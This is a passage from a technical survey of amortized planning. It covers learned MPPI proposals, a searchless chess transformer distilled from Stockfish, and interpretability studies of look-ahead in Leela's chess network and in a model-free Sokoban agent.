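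The same small search works badly with TD-MPC2's weaker policy. It averages 433 on the Control Suite, compared with 367 for the policy alone and 657 for the planner. A poor policy needs the wide search that 512 random samples provide, because a few small adjustments are enough only when the proposals are already nearly right. Choosing the best of five good proposals helps a little even without the gradient step. On Humanoid Run, it raised BMPC's score from the policy's 458 to 496, and adding the gradient step raised it to 531.

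Fewer evaluations don't necessarily save much time. On Acrobot Swingup, Dream-MPC took 18.2 milliseconds per decision and the full planner took 18.8. The times are close because a graphics processor evaluates hundreds of samples in parallel. The difference in evaluations would probably matter more on a robot's onboard computer.

Step-MPPI keeps the random samples but shortens the horizon to a single step. In *Toward Single-Step MPPI via Differentiable Predictive Control*, Le, Tumu and Mangharam (2026) train a network to output the mean and spread of the samples for the present state, and learn the temperature and the weights of the one-step cost along with it. The controller draws 512 or 1,024 actions, predicts one step ahead for each, and averages them with MPPI's exponential weights. During training, the program simulates 20 or 40 steps of this controller, adds up the real cost, and adjusts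 all the learned parameters by differentiating through the MPPI update. A bonus for randomness keeps the samples from collapsing to a single action. The network has no planner to imitate, so the information about later steps comes from the long simulations and is stored in the proposals and the learned cost.

Le and colleagues compared Step-MPPI with ordinary MPPI using 16,384 samples, and with a raw policy trained on the same kind of long simulation.

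| Test | MPPI | Raw policy | Step-MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race car, time per decision | 16.5 ms | 2.9 ms | 7.5 ms |
| Four-legged robot, time per decision | 15.1 ms | 3.8 ms | 4.3 ms |
| Four-legged robot, successes in 100 trials | 83 | 95 | 100 |
| City traffic as in training, vehicles left at the end | 10,533 | 133 | 157 |
| Heavier traffic, vehicles left at the end | 13,906 | 9,782 | 687 |

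The traffic controller regulates the flow between city districts. In conditions like those in training, the raw policy clears the roads about as well as Step-MPPI. When the busiest parts of the network start with 25% more vehicles, the raw policy leaves 74 times as many vehicles on the roads as before, and Step-MPPI leaves about four times as many. One step of sampling evidently corrects many of the network's mistakes in unfamiliar states. But some of Step-MPPI's advantage may come from training, because Le and colleagues trained the two networks separately and didn't test Step-MPPI's network without sampling.

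Ordinary MPPI is a weak baseline in the traffic test. It did slightly worse than leaving every control at its maximum, so its poor result is little evidence of how a good planner would handle heavier traffic. With 40 steps and many controls, random sampling rarely finds a useful plan, and learned proposals help most in such cases.

Le and colleagues tested only in simulation. Boyalakuntla and colleagues trained only in simulation but also used a real robot arm, which had to fit a wrench over a nut. On the familiar nut size, PL-MPC succeeded in 23 of 31 trials and Lin and colleagues' method in 19 of 31, a difference that could easily be chance. The trials compare two ways of training a planner and its policy together, so they don't show how well either policy would control the arm without planning.

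## Chess without search: a transformer trained on Stockfish

In expert iteration and BMPC, the planner improves along with the network. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed planner, Stockfish 16, which was then the strongest chess engine. Stockfish searches through moves and replies, skips branches that can't change its choice, and scores the positions it reaches with a small neural network. Ruoss and colleagues used it to label positions from human games, then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on those labels. Any remaining gap between the transformer and Stockfish must come from the labels, the training or the network.

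### The data and the three targets

The positions come from 10 million games played on the website Lichess in February 2023. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in about 530 million positions, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion action values, which would take about 8,864 days to compute on a single processor. The dataset is public as ChessBench.

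Stockfish scores a position in hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula, 100/(1 + exp(−0.00368 × score)), converts this to a win percentage, so a lead of one pawn becomes 59% and a lead of five becomes 86%. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin.

The largest network has 270 million parameters in 16 layers. There were three possible training targets:

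- *Action values.* The network reads a position and a move, and predicts the win percentage after that move. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the highest value.
- *State values.* The network reads only a position. The program tries each legal move and picks the one whose resulting position is worst for the opponent.
- *Behavioral cloning.* The network reads a position and predicts Stockfish's best move in one pass.

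The three transformers in the table below use action values. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move in the solution is right.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Lichess blitz rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 2,054 (bots) | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2,259 | 2,156 (bots) | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2,299 | 2,299 (bots), 2,895 (humans) | 95.4% |
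| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | – | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, values of legal moves | 1,992 | – | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | – | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 2,224 (bots) | 88.6% |
| Leela, values of legal moves | 2,418 | 2,318 (bots) | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 2,620 (bots) | 99.6% |
| Stockfish as teacher, 50 ms per move | 2,711 | 2,713 (bots) | 99.8% |
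| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2,935 | 2,940 (bots) | 100.0% |

The transformer is 412 Elo below its teacher, so it would score about 9% against it. The teacher is weaker than it could be because it spends 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including the hopeless ones. Stockfish gains another 224 Elo when it can divide roughly the same total time unevenly among the moves.

The transformer nearly matches AlphaZero with search on puzzles but is 171 Elo weaker in games, so puzzle scores understate the gap. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a searchless Leela network directly on puzzle solutions, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo.

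### Why the ratings can't be compared

Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to every player in a pool would change no prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only relative to opponents in the same pool. Ruoss and colleagues fixed their tournament scale by setting the largest transformer to 2,299, its Lichess rating against bots. Its two ratings match because of this choice, so the tournament rating does not independently confirm the Lichess one.

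The same network earned a rating of 2,895 when it played only humans. If both ratings were on one scale, a player with the higher rating would be expected to score 97% against a player with the lower one. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. People resign lost games, while bots play on and sometimes avoid losing. Few people on Lichess play bots, so the two pools are barely connected. Bots may also punish tactical mistakes more severely. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that the network often sacrificed pieces to create difficult problems, even when the sacrifice was unsound. They also found that a single blunder per game explained most of its losses to bots.

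A rating of 2,895 is in the range of grandmasters on Lichess, but it comes from 174 games. The blog post *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* pointed out that people who challenge bots may not be typical players. The developers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against humans, and the critic accepted this. But people have little time to calculate in such fast games. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" because nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where only the human could use the extra time. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the word for a newer Leela network, but the only games against humans it reports are five wins over one player rated above 2,100.

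Lists of computer engines form another rating pool. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating on one such list as 3,652. The transformer's 2,895 comes from a different pool, so the 757-point difference doesn't measure the gap in strength.

### The step of search that remains

At every turn, a program generates all the legal moves, has the transformer score each one, and plays the best. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as playing without explicit search, but it is a planner that looks one move ahead. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as depth-one search. The network now evaluates where each move leads, but a hand-written program still compares the scores.

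Behavioral cloning removes that step, and the player gets weaker. In smaller tests with 9 million parameters and 1 million games, the cloned policy solved 65.7% of puzzles, the state-value network 77.5%, and the action-value network 83.3%. But the action-value network was trained on about 30 times as many labels, since each position has about 30 legal moves. When all three networks had 40 million labels, the two value networks played equally well and the cloned policy was about 250 Elo weaker.

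The missing comparison probably explains only part of that loss. Cloning labels record only the best move, like the chosen-move targets in Hex, which made the network there about 50 Elo weaker. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all moves would largely close the gap.

AlphaZero and Leela help separate the two causes, because their policies learn from visit counts. Choosing moves by value still beats choosing them by policy, by 215 Elo for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports differences of 72 and 92 Elo for two other Leela networks. Comparing moves by value therefore seems to add roughly 70 to 215 Elo even when the policy has good labels, but it requires running the network about 20 to 30 times per move.

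Choosing moves by comparing their estimated values can also produce a weaker player than imitation if the estimates are poor, because one badly overestimated move out of 30 is enough to lose a game. Ye and colleagues trained networks of about 7 million parameters on only 100,000 games. Their cloned policy reached 1,467 Elo, but their state-value player reached only 1,078. Adding a tree search of 100 simulations gave 1,469, about the same as the cloned policy.

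### What success on new positions shows

About 15% of the positions in the test games, mostly from openings, also appear in the training data, but only 1.3% of the puzzle positions do. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorization can't explain the results, and that the transformer has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based method of estimating values.

The first conclusion is well supported, since a table of stored positions would fail on nearly every puzzle. The second is true if it means only that the network's outputs resemble Stockfish's, but it doesn't follow that the network searches. A program that counts nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on can score positions nobody has seen without considering a single move. A large network could combine thousands of subtler features in the same way, including patterns that usually signal a winning tactic. Similarly,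 the stored control law −x/2 gives the planner's answer in states where nobody ran the planner.

The effect of depth is slightly more suggestive. A search repeats similar steps, which a transformer could spread over its layers, so deeper networks might be able to search further. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same:

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
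|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

Depth helps up to a point, but it also lets a network build more complex features without any search. The drop from two layers to four suggests that training difficulties also affect these numbers. Better evidence has to come from examining a network's internals, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

### Would a larger network close the gap?

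Increasing the network from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo, or about 60 per doubling. The next doubling added 40, with an uncertainty of about 20. If every further doubling also added 40, matching the teacher would take about ten more doublings, or roughly 300 billion parameters. This is a crude extrapolation, and the gains may well keep shrinking.

More data also helped. Networks with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit when trained on 10,000 games, but not when trained on 100,000. When Ruoss and colleagues sampled positions as often as they occur in real games instead of removing duplicates, common openings dominated the data and puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

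A stronger teacher did not help. Raising Stockfish's time from 50 to 500 milliseconds per move changed the student's puzzle accuracy from 84.0% to 83.3%. At least with 9 million parameters, the student seems to be limited by how well it can learn Stockfish's evaluations, not by how good those evaluations are.

### How the transformer fails

The network's only input is the current board, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which is a draw. The program has to check for such moves and reset their value to 50%. Even with this check, the program can't plan to avoid a repetition several moves away.

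The network can also fail to finish games it is winning. The labels give every forced mate a value of 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in five fall into the same bin, and in one game the network chose the slower mate. It may keep switching between winning plans until it blunders or the game is drawn. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose when the top five moves all score above 99%, so the player rated 2,895 used some search. The failure is little evidence about the network's internal computation, because its labels never distinguished fast wins from slow ones. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, removed the need for Stockfish by also training their network to output the engine's chosen move.

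The tactical errors show more about what search adds. In one game, the transformer strongly favored capturing a knight with its rook and rated Black as better, while Stockfish rated White as better. At its next move, the transformer's estimate agreed with Stockfish's. Searching a move or two ahead would probably have produced that estimate in time to reject the capture.

### Unusual positions and other rules

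Chess960 shuffles the pieces on each side's back row, which makes memorized openings useless. The 9-million-parameter transformer had a Lichess rating of 2,054 in ordinary chess and 1,539 in Chess960. The size of the drop in playing strength is uncertain because the two ratings come from different pools of players.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran broader tests on a 270-million-parameter cloned policy. They trained it on ChessBench after removing positions that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as a board with three white queens. They also let the network make illegal moves to see whether it had learned the rules.

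| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kind | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The rules carry over well, which is further evidence that the model did not memorize whole boards. The last column is harder to interpret. With up to fifteen knights against a lone king, many moves should win easily, so a move that differs from Stockfish's may be just as good.

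Full games are a better test. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network scored 61% in ordinary chess and 36% in Chess960. Full-strength Stockfish had already played the first ten moves of each Chess960 game, so the network struggled beyond the opening. Much of what it learned evidently depends on familiar arrangements of pieces. The network could still be searching internally, since a search that relied on value estimates learned from ordinary chess would also get worse in Chess960.

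In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network scored only 15% against engines adapted to the variant, though it won 76 of its 250 games as Black. Those wins don't necessarily show that it adapted to the new objective, because capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, and nothing in its input could indicate that the objective had changed. Mészáros and colleagues tested only a cloned policy, and an action-value network might do better in all these games.

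### Where the gap stands now

*How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (Leela Chess Zero, February 2024) reported that Leela's newest policy solved more hard puzzles with one pass per position than DeepMind's transformer did by scoring every move. Monroe and colleagues later compared the players in games. Their 191-million-parameter network treats each square as a separate input and adjusts the connections between squares to suit the way pieces move. It learned from Leela's searches of 600 positions per move.

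| Player | Elo | Computation per move (billion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2,299 | 427 |
| Chessformer, policy only | 2,374 | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, values of legal moves | 2,466 | 152 |

The policy is stronger than the older transformer, uses less than a fiftieth of the computation, and has no comparison step. Monroe and colleagues also set the older transformer's rating to 2,299 Elo, so the best searchless player is now about 245 Elo below the Stockfish teacher, though the two tournaments had different entrants. Architecture and training data evidently mattered more than size.

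Ye and colleagues trained a network that predicts a short line of future moves and positions along with its next move, and refines the whole prediction over 20 passes. Trained on 100,000 games, it reached 1,995 Elo, compared with 1,521 for an action-value network trained on about 30 times as many labels. The network looks ahead along one line, which it learned to predict from lines Stockfish supplied during training, rather than comparing several. Nobody seems to have tested this method at ChessBench's full scale.

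Search still adds a lot to a good network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* measured one network of 6.3 million parameters at 1,658 Elo without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Half of the gain came from the first 100 simulations. A little search may help so much partly because the network often already ranks the right move near the top. In the positions that Miłosz and colleagues' starting network got wrong, the correct move was its second choice 71% of the time.

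Monroe and colleagues also tested Chessformer inside Leela's search, where it added more than 100 Elo. Leela later beat Stockfish in the final of an online engine tournament.

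## Look-ahead inside the Leela chess network

Strong play on new positions couldn't show whether DeepMind's transformer searches internally. Researchers have looked inside a similar model, Leela Chess Zero's policy network. It is also a distilled planner, because it learns from the visit counts of a tree search. The version Jenner and colleagues examined has 15 layers and about 100 million parameters, and it learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network.

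The network keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square separately. A move's score depends only on the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the move's target). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves on their squares in the same way, so they looked for them there.

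### Three tests for look-ahead

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it there, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. Counting both players' moves, the rook's is the third. If the network looks ahead, information stored at h4 should affect how likely it is to play the knight to g6.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They removed the puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve, because those might not need look-ahead, and the ones that the main network got wrong, which left about 22,500.

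They first used activation patching, copying activations from a slightly altered board. They chose changes, such as moving one piece, that greatly altered the main network's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far this lowered the log odds of the right move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the first move's target mattered most in the last ones. In the example, this fits information reaching h4 in the middle of the network and then moving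 to g6, where it can affect the knight's move.

The second test was attention ablation, which sets attention weights to zero so that one square no longer receives information from another. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often passed information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Zeroing that single weight lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

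They also found 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, they blocked these heads from moving information out of the third move's target square. When the heads matched the piece that would land there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is probably the most convincing test, because a network that only recognized a familiar kind of sacrifice would gain little from computing what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

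The third test used a probe to predict the third move's target square from the network's activations, given the first move's target square. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

These results cover only hard tactical puzzles that the network had already solved. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they can't yet describe the algorithm it uses.

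### Longer lines

Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the player's third and fourth. The results depended heavily on the pattern of captures. Patching the fifth move's target square had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured on the square where the player's piece had landed and the player then moved elsewhere. It had almost no effect when the fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to.

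The same pattern held for the third move, and the head in layer 12 that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth. This reuse suggests something more general than a separate response for each tactic. But that head matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other lines. In some kinds of puzzle, no single head stood out. A hand-written search would apply the same steps to all of these lines.

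The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its target square had a small effect, and a probe predicted that square only slightly better than a probe trained on a random network did. Cruz puts the seventh move near the limit of the network's look-ahead and acknowledges that the tests can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Two lines at once

Cruz also tested whether the network looks ahead along more than one line. The test required puzzles where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and gave a fairly high probability to one continuation of each. The moves also had to land on different squares, so that patching one line didn't directly damage the other. Only about 600 of four million puzzles qualified.

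In these puzzles, patching the target square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the *first* move in the other. The network therefore seems to go beyond look-ahead along a single line by representing two lines at once, with a later move in each affecting its choice of first move.

However, competing learned responses could produce the same switch. The network's move probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers one move's probability raises the others. The choice would switch in the same way if the network assessed each first move separately, using the move that usually follows it, and never estimated how good the final positions were. Every policy network, even one that relies entirely on learned responses, compares moves in the sense that it gives the highest-scoring move the highest probability. The effects also varied by puzzle type, and the groups Cruz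 reports contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* studies a newer and larger Leela network. It breaks the network's activity down into many simple features, such as "the opponent's rook covers this square", and finds the 100 that most affect each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets share about 13 features, an overlap of 7% of the distinct features across both sets. When the network rates one move much higher than the other, the overlap is under 2%. Switching off a feature affects other features for the same move much more than features for the rival move.

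So the network seems to assess rival moves largely in parallel, and most of the competition between them may happen at the output. Together, these studies give evidence that the network looks ahead along a few lines at once, but they don't show that it scores the positions where those lines end and uses the scores to choose a move.

### Solutions that the output discards

Even a correct look-ahead doesn't guarantee the right move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the same network as Jenner and Cruz with a method called the logit lens. It switches off everything the later layers would add and feeds the result straight into the part of the network that outputs moves. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. They then had the layers play each other:

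| Network stopped after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14, the full network | 2,268 |

Most of the playing strength appears in the last few layers. In some puzzles, though, an earlier layer ranks the correct move first but the full network plays a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Their figures imply that about 450 of 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles were forgotten, almost 40% of the puzzles the full network failed. They saw the same effect in several other Leela networks.

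They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues except that the network had to fail. They also required the network to give each of its own later moves a probability above 50% after the right first move was played. So in these puzzles the network can finish the winning line but doesn't start it. Of the solutions, 87% involve a sacrifice and 46% end in checkmate, with about half of those checkmates coming on the player's second move.

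An early or middle layer could land on the right first move by luck rather than look-ahead, because these layers tend to prefer aggressive moves, and about 77% of the right first moves are checks and 78% are captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and a probe could predict the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 86% of the puzzles they patched.

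They also tested whether the earlier layers' solution depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Zeroing the single attention weight in layer 12 displaced the right move in 29.9% of these puzzles, while zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights displaced it in 9.8%. Also zeroing the corresponding weight in a second head, which partly backs up the first, raised the rate from 29.9% to 44.4%.

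Look-ahead evidently still works in most forgotten puzzles, and the solution depends on it in a substantial share of them. These rates are lower bounds because the information can take other routes through the network. Luck and learned responses may still account for some of the remaining cases.

### A preference for safe moves

In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution is still there after the last layer's attention step, so the final feed-forward step must remove it. The move that replaces it is usually quiet, with no capture or check.

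Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. To test this, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish, which score features such as king safety and threats separately. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change each score on average. The late layers increasingly favor moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and put less weight on attacking.

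They then tested the cause by steering, adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's activations. They calculated these numbers from ordinary game positions to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Steering at layer 13 raised the success rate on the 10,000 ordinary puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the best setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose the setting. Steering in random directions helped much less.

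This is good evidence that safe-play preferences contribute to the failures, but the 71.7% probably overstates their role. Steering also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so in those cases it wasn't recovering a forgotten solution. Almost all the forgotten solutions start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any steering toward aggressive moves should find many of them. Sandmann and colleagues checked for this by measuring how well each evaluation term distinguishes such moves from others. Three of the four safety-related terms worked better for steering than that measure would predict.

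When steering as early as layer 2 recovered a forgotten puzzle, the right move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the improvement came in the last layer. The steering had mainly weakened the last layer's tendency to discard the solution. Nobody has yet worked out how that layer implements the preference.

Giving less weight to safety may not make the network a better player, since sacrifices work far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games. The Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzles became much weaker in games.

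The newer network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* has a similar weakness. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and prefers another move, a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Switching off a feature that detects a White pawn unrelated to the checkmate raises the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%. Here too, defensive considerations seem to outweigh a win that the network has partly worked out, though this is only one position.

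### The network's errors and its teacher's

A distilled network can be wrong because its teacher was wrong. To test for this, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on every puzzle, using the settings that had generated the network's training data, and compared the network's output with the target the search would have supplied. The search typically ran for about 860 visits on forgotten puzzles and 810 on solved ones. Cross-entropy, measured in nats, is the training loss, and lower is better.

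| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Search's visits to the right move, average | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Probability of the right move at layer 13, median | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Probability of the right move in the output, median | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Cross-entropy with the search at layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Cross-entropy with the search in the output | 2.22 | 0.52 |

The search, which serves as the network's teacher, visited the right move most often in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. Its training labels for these positions would therefore almost always have been right, but Sandmann and colleagues think the positions most likely never appeared in training.

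The table also suggests why training leaves the last layer as it is. That layer moves the output 0.50 nats closer to the search on solved puzzles and 0.51 nats further away on forgotten ones. Some of this contrast follows from sorting the puzzles by whether the output was right. But training minimizes the average loss, so it keeps a preference for safe moves that helps in many common positions even if it hurts in a few rare ones. The network can learn both look-ahead and this preference from the same visit counts, and its output may not follow look-ahead when the two conflict.

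The search avoids the error even though it uses the same network. The network outputs the chances of a win, a draw and a loss as well as move probabilities. In the forgotten puzzles, its estimate of the chance of winning rises from an average of 21.6% before the player moves to 75.6% after the right move. The network can therefore recognize the winning position once the right move has been made, and the search tries that move. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network rates the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose, so a program that compared only those two moves by value would almost always correct the mistake.

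This may partly explain the ratings in the previous section, where Leela played better when choosing moves by value than by policy. It also means some of the gap between the raw policy and the search comes from solutions the network found but didn't use. A larger network wouldn't necessarily close that part of the gap.

Training on the network's own games can recover some of these solutions. Miłosz and colleagues proposed that rewarding wins would make suppressed solutions the network's top choice again. In most of the puzzles their newer network learned to solve, the right move had been its second or third choice. It learned none in which the right move had started with a probability below about 5%. This fits their method, which learns only from moves the network tries. A tree search is less restricted, because it can quickly increase its visits to an unlikely move after finding a good result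 there.

### What it costs to repair the errors

Sandmann and colleagues also ran Leela with its normal search, limiting how many positions it could search per move. With a limit of one, Leela plays the network's first choice. They compared the full network with a version that took its move probabilities from layer 13. The table gives the share of puzzles in which Leela played the right first move.

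| Positions searched | Forgotten, full network | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

Each new position usually requires another run of the network, so correcting half of the errors takes about eight times as much computation as the raw policy, and correcting 92% takes about 128 times as much. To reach the same success rate, Leela has to search roughly two to three times as many positions with the full network's probabilities as with those from layer 13.

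The extra search is needed because the search rule described in the section on Go delays the first visit to an unlikely move. Suppose the network's favorite move has a probability of 0.5 and an average value of 0, while unvisited moves start at −0.3. If only two moves matter and the exploration constant is 1.75, a solution with a probability of 0.16 gets its first visit after about five visits to the favorite, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets it after about 28.

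The last layer helps on solved puzzles, but its advantage almost disappears once Leela can search eight positions. It matters most when the network plays without search and nothing can correct its mistakes.

The full network did not find the right move in 71 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles at any search limit Sandmann and colleagues tried. The training search missed 49, and in most of those the network rated the position after the right move as losing. This made the search unlikely to return to that move, because it uses the same network to evaluate positions.

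## Planning without a planner as teacher: Sokoban

The Leela network learned from the results of a tree search, so its look-ahead might have depended on having a planner to imitate. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play the puzzle game Sokoban without a planner. They used *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which nothing in the program predicts where a move leads. Other researchers have since found plans in such networks and worked out much of how the networks build them.

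### A game with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8×8 squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target.

Finishing a level earns 10 points, each box placed on a target earns 1, and each step carries a small penalty. Going for the nearest point can be a mistake. For example, if one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target are at the far end, pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but seals the corridor. The player has to work out the route to the far box before making the first push.

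Guez and colleagues used a *deep repeated ConvLSTM* (DRC), a recurrent network with three layers of 32 channels each. Every channel holds one number for each square of the board, and a layer updates a square mainly from the 3×3 block of squares around it. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times with the same weights, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run is called a *tick*. The network carries the result of the last tick into the next move.

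After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and an agent with an explicit model of the game solved 84%. Guez and colleagues then made the trained DRC stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board didn't change, but the extra ticks let the network solve about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without the grid of numbers did not improve with the extra steps.

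Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them in ten hours, while a larger DRC acting alone solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

### A plan stored as a map

Improving with extra time suggests planning but doesn't show what the network computes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC and used probes to look for two facts about each square:

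- *Agent approach direction:* the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, or "never".
- *Box push direction:* the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, yet it did far better than a probe given the board. Probes that predicted the player's action a fixed number of steps ahead, from one to ten, did only slightly better than probes given only the board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a map of what will happen at each square, rather than as a numbered list of moves.

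Reading the map after every tick shows how the plan forms. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they meet. Some early routes are impossible because the player couldn't get behind the box to push it, and the network replaces them with longer ones. When two boxes are headed for the same target, the network reroutes one of them.

These are selected examples, many from levels that Bush and colleagues designed by hand, but some are demanding. In five levels, they added a wall across a planned route after play had begun, and the network found a way around it every time. When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five levels, whereas a planner that started afresh at every step would have found all five shortcuts.

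In further levels built like the corridor example, the network had to stand still for some number of steps before it could solve at least half of them. It needed no steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14. Each additional four squares therefore took one more step, or about three more ticks, as expected if the route grows a little at each tick. In the longest corridors, the early plan was to push the box straight onto the target, and it changed once the route from the far end had reached the entrance.

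### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues edited the map to test whether it controls behavior. A probe scores each direction by multiplying the numbers at a square, g, by that direction's weights, w, and adding up the results. Replacing g with g + w raises the direction's score, so it should write that direction into the plan.

They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short route. They wrote "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction on the first square of the long one. An edit succeeded if the player then finished the level by the long route. The control edits used random weights of similar size.

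| Layer edited | Player walks the long way | Control | Player pushes the box the long way | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

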